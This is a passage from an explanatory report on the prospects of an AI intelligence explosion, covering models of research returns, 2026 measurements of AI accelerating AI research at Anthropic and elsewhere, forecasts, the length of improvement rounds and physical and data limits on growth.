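In Tadepalli's model, when AI can do 90% of research tasks, making it twice as efficient achieves nothing, because people are the bottleneck. Going from 99% to 99.9% achieves almost nothing unless AI also becomes more efficient, because the same AI labour has to cover more tasks. An explosion in the model therefore requires both capability and efficiency to grow fast enough, and the slower of the two determines the rate of progress in the long run.

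He expresses each requirement as a return to research that, like r, must exceed 1. For capability, this means the ceiling set by human-only tasks must more than double each time cumulative research effort doubles. In the model, the share of work left for people never reaches zero, but an explosion can still happen if that share shrinks fast enough.

Tadepalli estimates efficiency returns at 1.07, the value of r given earlier, and capability returns at 3.45. The capability estimate depends on how quickly the human-only share is shrinking. Nobody has measured this directly, so he infers it from METR's time horizons, which had doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to additional training compute. He concludes that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work people still have to do, based on how working hours divide between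 short and long tasks in METR's collection.

With these figures, better software alone would cut the human-only share by about two thirds each year. Each doubling of cumulative research would raise the ceiling about elevenfold, more than the twofold rise needed.

That wide margin depends on weak data. The 60% figure comes from 15 tasks longer than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. Either including tasks longer than one hour or assuming that tasks cannot substitute for one another lowers the capability returns from 3.45 to about 1.4. Making both changes lowers them to about 0.5, which is too low for an explosion. Tadepalli also assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it, but on the Remote Labor Index, models failed at some quick jobs and succeeded at longer ones.

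### What the 49% means

To see how much these uncertainties matter, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input at random from a range of plausible values.

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Capability and efficiency both grow fast enough | 49% |
| Only capability does | 37% |
| Only efficiency does | 7% |
| Neither does | 7% |

Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. Knowing exactly how fast it improves would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%. No explosion occurs in the fifth of simulations where efficiency improves most slowly, but one occurs in 85% of the fifth where it improves fastest.

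The 49% is the share of draws that meet both conditions, and Tadepalli warns against reading it as the probability of an intelligence explosion. He chose the ranges to cover the published evidence, and different ranges would give a different share. For example, the lowest of his four estimates of efficiency progress is the 2.6-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues found to be independent of scale, and he gives it only a sixth of the weight. Giving it more weight would lower the share, although it measures the efficiency of training and the model requires a figure for the efficiency of running AI.

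The inputs also come from different periods, when people did most of the research and the supply of chips kept growing. The value of σ comes from another economic model, because no one has measured how well AI research tasks substitute for one another.

The model behind the 49% includes only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute for experiments, so the figure would not be a forecast even if the inputs were perfect. If Whitfill and Wu's estimate for large experiments is right, those researchers would add almost nothing while the number of large experiments stayed fixed, and many of the simulated explosions would not happen.

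The model also leaves out some things that could make an explosion more likely. If AI became much better than any person at choosing what to research, the model would show this only as higher efficiency on that one task. The model also doesn't cover AI that can do every research task. Such AI would remove the limit set by human-only tasks, so only efficiency and the supply of experiments could hold progress back.

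## Evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research

Most of the data behind the estimates of r come from years when people did nearly all AI research. By 2026 AI was doing much of the daily work at the leading companies, and several groups tried to measure how much this had sped up research. Their answers depend heavily on what they measured. At Anthropic, for example, code output per engineer rose eightfold, while the company's models improved about twice as fast as before.

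### Code and research decisions at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, 2026) gives the most detailed company figures. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day to the company's codebase as in 2024. Claude wrote more than 80% of the new code in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025.

Coding is only part of research, so writing eight times as much code doesn't make a researcher eight times as productive. In a July note, METR (2026) calculated what the eightfold figure would imply under standard economic models, and a researcher's total output more than doubled in every one. For example, suppose coding was half of the job and the two halves combine by multiplication (a Cobb-Douglas function). Eight times the code with no gain in the other half would then make a researcher √8, or about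 2.8, times as productive.

The calculation assumes that each line of code does as much useful work as before, which is doubtful. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain. Some of the new code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes to one class of errors, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but the company had evidently not thought them worth that much staff time.

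Anthropic also gives each new model the same research exercise, which is to take a program that trains a small AI model and make it run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The starting program left a lot of room for improvement, so real training runs would speed up by far less than 52 times.

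Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic's researchers found 129 moments in real work sessions when a colleague had taken a detour. They showed Claude only what had happened up to that point and asked it for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the person or the model had the better idea. It rated the model's idea as better 51% of the time for Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview.

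These were moments when the person was known to have chosen badly. In a second set of 127 moments, when the person's choice was already strong, the models made the better choice only about 20% of the time. If 64% and 20% hold in general, Claude would make the better choice more than half the time only if researchers chose badly in over two thirds of their decisions. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone, because the moments stayed the same while the models changed.

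### What researchers think of their own speed

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks Anthropic to publish the wording of the question and how long people spent answering it. METR (2026) had similar complaints about a survey in Anthropic's February risk report. METR considered the results weak evidence because of the sample size, coarse questions and framing, and because people are known to be bad at estimating how much AI helps them.

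METR (2026) got lower numbers in its own survey of technical workers, published in May. Respondents reported a median gain of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work, depending on the question's wording, and 3 times in speed. Speed can rise more than value if people use AI for quick jobs that matter less. With one fixed wording, respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew about earlier findings that people overestimate the benefit.

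A randomised trial would avoid this problem. In one that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI than without it. When METR tried again, the method failed. METR (2026) explained in February that some programmers were less likely to finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others worked on something else while an agent ran and could not say how long the task had taken. If people abandon the tasks that are slowest without AI, the trial underestimates how much AI helps.

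In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at or below 1%, since it cannot exceed 100%, but OpenAI did not say what it had reached. The growth suggests that OpenAI's researchers find the coding agents well worth the compute, but it doesn't show how much faster the research goes.

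### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best evidence so far is an outside investigation, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on eleven weeks of work with the company's internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees, and accepted no payment.

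METR measured recent AI progress using AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

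The estimate falls to 1.4 if models from all developers are included. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper, or that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

METR's best guess is that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If that figure is exact, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and Anthropic would be progressing at almost 1.2 times its old pace without it. METR thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year.

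Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), that includes the reasons for attributing the acceleration mainly to AI. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement for the 80% figure, although they can see much of the case for the doubled pace.

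Anthropic's estimates were close to METR's, but its public wording made them sound lower. In a document published in August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the document's indicators. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling caused by AI as a warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed that threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

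The doubling surprised some forecasters. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year. Part of the reason is that outsiders see only released models. Anthropic's unreleased models make it harder to argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the underlying pace had not changed. Adding recent ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

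### From faster models to faster researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made the researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates their speedup in three steps.

If better algorithms and more training compute each used to supply half of the growth in effective compute, and training compute keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall growth rate. Cotra allows for two to three times. Better algorithms require both labour and experiments, and if these matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of the gain, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the same pace takes even more labour after several months. Cotra ends up at about 10 times, as if researchers did ten days' work every day.

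Anthropic's staff now informally report a gain of about 12 times from internal models, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to the calculated figure. But the calculation is very sensitive to its starting point. If the true acceleration is 1.4 times, algorithms need to improve only 1.8 times as fast, and the gain in labour before the last step is about threefold. Self-reports have also tended to be too high, so the agreement could easily be a coincidence.

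### Faster progress without a feedback loop

Models can improve faster for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of ability and found strong evidence in three, including the ECI and METR's time horizon. In all three, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which write out long working notes before they answer. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. People invented reasoning models, so a new kind of training could explain the acceleration without AI speeding up research.

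The newest scores are above even the recent trend. Epoch found in September 2026 that the best ECI score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above the previous best, which is more than four months of progress at that rate. But a single record is weak evidence of a change in the trend, because scores rise in steps when companies release new models.

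Revenue growth is another possible cause of faster AI progress. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Better AI can bring in more revenue from customers, which companies can spend on chips and staff to improve it further. This is also a feedback loop, and it can speed up progress even if AI contributes nothing to research.

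According to Decrypt, Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of ability had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment. But in an interview that The News International covered at the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

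The two statements can both be true. If ideas keep getting harder to find, a laboratory might need a lot of help from AI just to maintain its old pace, and AI would be a major factor without speeding up research. The situation may also have changed between the two dates. The October statement deserves more weight because, unlike the interview remark, it came with measurements.

Even if AI speeds up research, the speed-up need not sustain itself. If AI doubles the pace of research once and further improvements to AI do not raise it further, progress continues at the doubled pace. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving agents, makes the same distinction. A system can keep producing better agents with a fixed method of improvement, so better agents alone do not show that the method has improved.

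### Fifteen per cent per point

Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate how strong the feedback would have to be. They define self-sustaining acceleration as AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. It requires

return to research × research gain per ECI point × ECI points from better algorithms > 1

The first term is r. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, so r is ln 3 ÷ ln 3, or 1. The last term is 6.5, the slope of a line relating models' ECI scores to the natural logarithm of their training compute. They assume that better algorithms raise scores as much as an equal gain from extra compute would. The middle term then has to exceed

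1 ÷ (1 × 6.5) = 0.154

or about 15% per point. One can see why by following a single doubling of algorithmic efficiency, which adds 6.5 × ln 2, or about 4.5, points. When r is 1, research effort has to double to keep up the pace after each doubling, and 4.5 points do that only if each adds about 15%, continuously compounded.

To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In early 2025 it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. If it now makes them four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff estimated, the gain per point is

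ln 4 ÷ 16 = 0.087

or about 9%. That is well below the threshold. Over 16 points, 15% per point would have made researchers almost 12 times as productive.

The 9% is probably too high, because people overestimate their own gains and because the fourfold figure covers only human work, while research also needs experiments. But the threshold is just as uncertain, so the next table shows it for other values of r, with the 6.5 held fixed.

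| Basis for r | r | Gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, chess software | 0.83 | 19% |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 1 | 15% |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.89 | 8% |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year, research effort threefold | 2.1 | 7% |

In the last two rows, 9% would already be enough. The tenfold figure in the bottom row comes from an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite for the whole process of developing a model, including the work after its main training. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year if other companies are increasing their use of coding agents as quickly as OpenAI is. That would lower r and raise the threshold.

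Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain per point to rise as models improve. They note that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The average gain per point can hide such a rise. If the first eight of the 16 points made researchers 1.5 times as productive, or about 5% per point, the last eight must have added 12% per point for the total gain to reach fourfold.

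As a rough check, spreading the newer figure of 12 times over the same 16 points gives 15.5% per point, almost exactly the threshold. But staff gave that figure for newer models, which presumably score well above Opus 4.8, so the true average is lower. The increase from 4 to 12 times took about seven months. At twice the usual 14 points a year, Anthropic's models would have gained about 16 points in that time, which makes the threefold increase only about 7% per point. These numbers come from informal answers and mix two versions of the index, but there is no sign in them that the gain per point has risen since March.

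### Narrow and broad gains

AI could also get rapidly better at improving AI without getting much better at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to optimise algorithms, from broad capabilities, which matter for the rest of the economy. Algorithms can improve at an accelerating pace even if only the narrow capabilities feed back into research.

For broad capabilities to accelerate as well, better algorithms have to keep improving them. Suppose the feedback from narrow capabilities has a total strength of 1.2, and algorithms improve ever faster when that strength is above 1. Suppose also that each 1% gain in efficiency weakens the effect of algorithms on broad capabilities by 0.3%. Broad capabilities accelerate only if the first number minus the second is above 1, and here it is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9. Algorithms would keep accelerating, while the percentage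 growth rate of broad capabilities would fall.

Cunningham and colleagues think narrow acceleration is the more likely of the two in the near term, and expect it mainly where a computer can check the result, such as in software, games and mathematics. Even in these fields, it might not last. For example, if a program already runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed, further optimisation can at most double its speed.

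The 2026 measurements fit this picture fairly well. METR's doubling applies to well-specified tasks, and Claude achieved its 52-fold result on an exercise with a fixed goal and a clear score. Anthropic says large gaps remain when Claude has to choose goals. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* draws the same conclusion from two case studies, and argues that most tests of AI research cover only narrow tasks whose success is easy to verify.

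One experiment at Anthropic came closer to open-ended research. Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two people closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, for about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

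Anthropic replies to sceptics that AI seldom advances through brilliant ideas. It says most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude is already good at. If people only set directions, each could steer far more research than before. But Anthropic has already found that its engineers cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it, so waiting for human review reduces some of the gain.

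Gains on narrow tasks could also lead to broader ones. Cunningham and colleagues imagine a system that optimises benchmarks and happens to discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything.

A more detailed record of which research tasks AI can do would make both kinds of progress easier to follow. Epoch AI has made a first attempt. It divided the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rated how far current AI automates each one, on a scale from 0 to 5. The ratings are Epoch's own judgements, but repeating them would show whether AI is starting to automate the tasks that have so far needed people.

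### Forecasts of automated AI research

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* describes a pilot study from August 2025, before most of these measurements existed. AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events) estimated the probability that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029. Cunningham and colleagues report median estimates of 20% for the experts and 8% for the superforecasters.

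Those forecasts now look low. ECI scores rise roughly in line with the logarithm of effective compute, so when scores rise twice as fast, effective compute is growing at about twice the rate. If METR's estimate for Anthropic is right, the company had got halfway from its old growth rate to triple that rate by October 2026, with more than two years left. The slowdown in ideas that limits any speed-up could still keep Anthropic from reaching triple, and other companies may be further behind.

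In May 2026, Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 there would be AI that "could autonomously build its own successor". Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, cites results on tests of programming and longer tasks, including Mythos Preview's score of 93.9% on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs. These tests mostly cover well-specified work, so the forecast also depends on AI's judgement improving. The forecast doesn't cover speed, since an AI could build its successor unaided and still take as long as people do.

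*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes a leading company automating its coding and then its research during 2027. In December 2025 the group released a new model that put full automation of coding about three years later than their earlier model had, largely because they expected AI to help less before then. Mowshowitz judges the speed-up METR measured to be several months ahead of the original scenario, and Cotra thinks it points to much earlier dates than the group has projected.

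Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz quotes a slower extrapolation by Benjamin Todd from Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year. Both extend a trend of about a year at a single company. Cotra's extrapolation also assumes that each gain in AI's ability speeds up research enough to make the next gain come sooner. Cunningham and colleagues' central estimates imply that AI had not yet reached that point.

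## How long each round takes and where the doublings would stop

Most of the growth equations above treat AI progress as continuous, as if each small gain in ability sped up research at once. In practice, AI improves in rounds. A person or an AI must find an improvement and build it into a working system before that system can help find the next one. Ord compares this to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length. The steps in AI research can last months or years, and Ord shows that growth cannot reach infinity in a finite time unless the steps shrink towards zero.

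### Fitting infinitely many rounds into a finite time

The generation time is the time it takes to go once around the loop. Let Tₙ be the generation time of the nth round and Aₙ the ability of AI at the end of it. Ord proves that growth is singular exactly when both of these are true:

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + ... adds up to a finite time

Aₙ eventually passes every finite level as n increases

Each round adds a finite amount of ability, so ability can become infinite only after infinitely many rounds. For all of them to fit in before the singular date, generation times must shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes divide a journey into infinitely many steps. Even with infinitely many rounds, ability stays below some ceiling if the gains shrink too quickly.

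Suppose each round doubles AI's ability and takes half as long as the one before, starting at 12 months. This is the classic doubling sequence on a shorter timescale, and ability becomes infinite at month 24. Now suppose instead that no round can take less than a month, perhaps because developers need that long to train and test a new system. The table compares these two cases with a third, in which every round takes a year.

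| Month | Rounds keep halving | No round under one month | Every round takes 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2-fold | 2-fold | 2-fold |
| 18 | 4-fold | 4-fold | 2-fold |
| 22.5 | 16-fold | 16-fold | 2-fold |
| 24 | infinite | 32-fold | 4-fold |
| 30 | | 2,048-fold | 4-fold |
| 36 | | about 131,000-fold | 8-fold |

A one-month minimum for each round prevents the singularity, but ability still grows enormously. Without the minimum, ability would reach 131,000 times its starting level about eight minutes before month 24, and the minimum delays this by eleven and a half months. A longer minimum slows growth much more. If no round can take less than three months, ability grows only 256-fold by month 36.

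Growth that leads to a singularity can also be very slow for a long time, even compared with growth that doesn't. Two of Ord's examples show this if the first round takes 12 months and ability starts at 1. In one, the nth round takes 12/n months and multiplies ability by 2 to the power of its current level. The total time has no limit as rounds are added, so there is no singularity, but after four rounds, at month 25, ability is a 620-digit number. In the other, the nth round takes slightly less time, 12/n^1.01 months, and adds just 1/n to ability. Ability is about 3 after two years and about 70 after fifty, but it becomes infinite after a century.

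### Why doubling times can mislead

A shrinking doubling time is the usual sign of an intelligence explosion, but it combines how long a round takes with how much the round achieves:

doubling time = generation time ÷ log₂(Aₙ ÷ Aₙ₋₁)

A one-second round that doubles ability has the same doubling time as a two-second round that quadruples it. If the gains grow fast enough, the doubling time can fall towards zero even though every round takes the same time. For example, under one of Moravec's growth laws, ability grows at a rate equal to its square and becomes infinite after a year. The next table applies that law in yearly rounds, so each year's gain is the square of ability at the start of the year.

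| Year | Ability at the end of the year | Generation time | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 6 | 12 months | 7.6 months |
| 3 | 42 | 12 months | 4.3 months |
| 4 | 1,806 | 12 months | 2.2 months |
| 5 | 3.3 million | 12 months | 1.1 months |

This growth outpaces every exponential, but ability stays finite at every date. In continuous equations, this kind of growth occurs only in a narrow range of cases, such as the logarithmic law Kurzweil preferred. Ord argues that it becomes the normal result once a model includes the length of the rounds, because strong feedback is much easier to achieve than rounds that take almost no time.

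Rising growth rates therefore do not show that a singularity is coming. If ability grew by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third and so on, it would rise about 310-fold in a year but still be finite at every later date. Nobody can confirm or rule out a singularity from measurements over a limited period, because it depends on all the rounds still to come. Estimates of r are also limited, because they describe returns only over the range that researchers have measured. Ord would count an r above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, but would also look at how fast and how far companies can shorten their rounds. He suggests that governments consider requiring leading companies to report their generation times.

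### From seconds to decades

AI could improve itself through many loops, and a round takes far longer in some than in others. The table combines rough figures from Ord and from *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025).

| What AI would improve | Time for one round |
|---|---|
| Scaffolding (the programs and instructions around a model) | seconds |
| Post-training (tuning after a model's main training) | a day or more |
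| Pretraining (the main training on large amounts of data) | about three months for the training run |
| Chip designs | weeks to start production, about a year to match the existing stock of chips |
| Chip factories | years |
| A new technology for printing circuits on chips | decades |

The fastest loops would probably soon stop producing improvements. An agent that keeps rewriting its own scaffolding might get better for a while, but Ord thinks it is very unlikely to take off if the underlying model stays the same. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over the fast loops first and then help shorten the slow ones, for example by finding quicker ways to build chip factories, so the slow loops would not necessarily hold back the fast ones.

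A round of pretraining takes much longer than the training run itself. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, explain that companies first run experiments at various scales, generate artificial training data and train models they never release. In early 2025, training a leading model took about three months, but one to two years passed between leading models, according to Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

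Epoch AI found that the length of training runs for leading language models has also grown, by about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expects runs to stop getting longer at around nine months, which they would reach in about 2027. A company planning a longer run would do better to start later, with better chips and algorithms. If AI made chips and algorithms improve much faster, the longest worthwhile run would be shorter.

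Eth and Davidson point out that AI could also make training faster. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can train a smarter model in the same time or an equally good one in half the time. Forethought uses this to estimate how much retraining would slow a software intelligence explosion. At its central values, software has to double five times before research on software goes twice as fast. For the whole round to go twice as fast, training also has to take half as long, which takes a sixth doubling, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. In an extreme case where a single doubling would otherwise be enough, the round needs two, so acceleration takes twice as long.

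Developers can only do this so often. Cutting a 100-day training run to less than a day takes seven doublings of efficiency, none of which makes the model smarter. The calculation also assumes that developers can keep dividing the work efficiently among their chips as runs get shorter. If they can't, retraining would cause a much longer delay.

The delay would also be longer if AI took over research suddenly, while training runs were still long. Forethought simulated this case with software that at first doubles every two to six weeks. The table shows how many months pass before ability becomes infinite in the simulation.

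| Software doublings needed to double the pace of research | No retraining | First training run of 30 days | First training run of 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

The simulated AI retrains itself continuously, so its rounds have no minimum length. Ord expects training time to reach a minimum, which would end singular growth early. The table is therefore a better guide to the size of the delay than to how the explosion would end.

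Nobody knows how short rounds could become. Davidson and colleagues think effective compute could conceivably end up doubling every day or so, about 100 times as fast as in recent years. One reason is that developers can test some post-training improvements within a day. Another is that fruit flies, whose brains are small computers, can multiply about a hundredfold in eight days. But a fly's brain can't run arbitrary programs, and chips that can might take much longer to make. They present daily doubling as a theoretical limit, not a forecast. They consider it very unlikely that AI would go from human level to superintelligence in minutes, hours or days, because compute is limited and training takes months.

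### How much room is left

Ord describes several limits on AI's intelligence, some much lower than others. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments, and it could not predict chaotic systems far ahead or win a game from a hopeless position. Growth could stop well below that level because of the energy available, the limits of silicon chips or neural networks, gaps in the training data, or flaws in the AI that starts the process. Forecasts that assume an intelligence explosion would end in a perfectly rational or all-knowing mind may therefore greatly overestimate the result.

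Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates how much effective compute could grow before it reached physical limits.

| Source of growth | Powers of ten | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | 12 | 40 |
| Better chips | 6 | 20 |
| More chips, using energy captured on Earth | 5 | 17 |
| More chips, using all the sun's energy | 9 more | 30 more |

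The figure for chips has the firmest basis. Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information, allows about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule. If an 8-bit operation erases about ten bits, a perfect chip could do 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, about three million times as many as today's chips. Existing kinds of chips could improve only about 200-fold. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle go beyond Landauer's limit.

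For energy, Forethought estimated that AI used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity and that this share could rise about 100-fold. Solar power on Earth could increase the total energy supply about 3,000-fold, so together these would let AI's energy use grow 300,000-fold. Some of that growth has already happened, since AI now uses tens of gigawatts, or roughly 1% of the world's electricity.

The software figure starts from the human brain, which Forethought estimates uses about 10²⁴ FLOP to learn over a lifetime. If AI that matches the best people takes 10²⁹ FLOP to train, software could improve by five powers of ten before it learned as efficiently as a brain. Forethought adds four to ten more because software could become more efficient than the brain. For example, people spend little of their lives on focused study, and evolution had to fit the brain into a living body. The total is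 9 to 15 powers of ten, with a midpoint of 12.

Davidson and Houlden's simulation used a similar range, with 6 to 16 powers of ten of further software gains, or about 20 to 53 doublings. They estimated the part beyond the brain by asking people with relevant expertise how much each possible improvement might add. Multiplied together, the low guesses gave 4 powers of ten and the high guesses gave 12. They cut the 12 to 10 because some of the gains might overlap.

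Readers who discussed the Forethought report online objected that almost nothing ruled out much larger numbers. One asked why better learning algorithms should improve on the brain 3- to 30-fold rather than 300-fold or 3-million-fold. Another pointed out that this ceiling alone could determine whether software gets only slightly better or AI improves itself to the limits of physics. Davidson agreed that the estimates were "especially speculative" and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. But he argued that ten orders of magnitude is about as much as computing hardware has improved in its entire history, so r could well fall below 1 before software improved that much. The objection therefore matters most if r stays high for many doublings.

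In recent years, a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 has taken about a thousandfold increase in effective compute, according to Davidson and colleagues. By that measure, forty doublings from better software, or about 12 powers of ten, would bring four more such jumps, not make AI a trillion times as intelligent. Six powers of ten from better chips would bring two.

### Training data above the human level

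Data could become a limit before physics does. Companies now improve their training data largely by drawing on human skill, for example by paying former bankers to build financial models for AI to learn from. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the best data that people can supply. To get past that ceiling, AI would have to create better examples than any person could, perhaps by thinking about each one for much longer. AI can already do this in some fields through reinforcement learning, but it takes more effort than collecting examples from people.

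AI's own discoveries could also slow its research. Today's models learned how to build AI partly from the millions of articles and programs people have written about existing methods. If AI invented a successor to the transformer, no such material would exist for it. An AI that needs far more examples than a person does might then be worse at research with the new method than with the old one.

Forethought argues that both problems would slow an explosion but not stop it from accelerating, because they would make each step harder by about the same proportion. If rounds of 12, 6 and 3 months each took 50% longer, they would last 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and each would still take half as long as the one before. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the explosion.

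This conclusion depends on the extra difficulty staying constant. If it doubled with every round, the same rounds would take 12 months each and progress would not accelerate. Liu and colleagues say the effort of checking that each new system is better could grow in this way. They also warn that a larger gain in one generation does not necessarily make the next one arrive sooner.

### From acceleration to a plateau

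The length of the rounds and the height of the ceiling determine how long an explosion would last. The next table again uses rounds that each double effective compute. The first takes 12 months, and each later round is half as long as the last until the rounds reach a minimum length. The three ceilings are the low end of Davidson and Houlden's range, Forethought's midpoint and the high end of Davidson and Houlden's range.

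| Shortest possible round | 20 doublings | 40 doublings | 53 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 years | 11 years | 14 years |
| 1 month | 3.2 years | 4.9 years | 6 years |
| 1 day | 2.0 years | 2.1 years | 2.1 years |

With daily rounds, the height of the ceiling hardly affects when AI reaches it. If each round takes at least three months, AI takes 6 to 14 years to reach the ceiling, which would leave people far more time to respond. All these times are probably too short, because progress would slow as AI got close to the ceiling.

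Ord thinks an explosion might go through several phases. The table matches them to the example with a one-month minimum and a ceiling of 40 doublings.

| Phase | What happens | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | People do the research and ability grows exponentially at a human pace | before the first round |
| 1 | AI does more of the work, rounds get shorter and growth is faster than exponential | the first 22.5 months |
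| 2 | Rounds cannot get any shorter and growth is exponential at a machine's pace | one doubling a month |
| 3 | Improvements run out and ability levels off | from around the fifth year |

Phase 2 is exponential only if every round improves ability by the same proportion. If every round added the same amount instead, growth would be linear. For the change from phase 2 to phase 3, Ord uses the standard equation for growth that approaches a ceiling K:

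dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

Here k is the growth rate when ability is far below the ceiling, K. Ability still grows at 90% of that rate when it reaches a tenth of K, and at 50% when it reaches half of K. If ability initially doubled every month, it would go from a tenth to half of the ceiling in only about three months, so there would be little warning that growth was about to level off.

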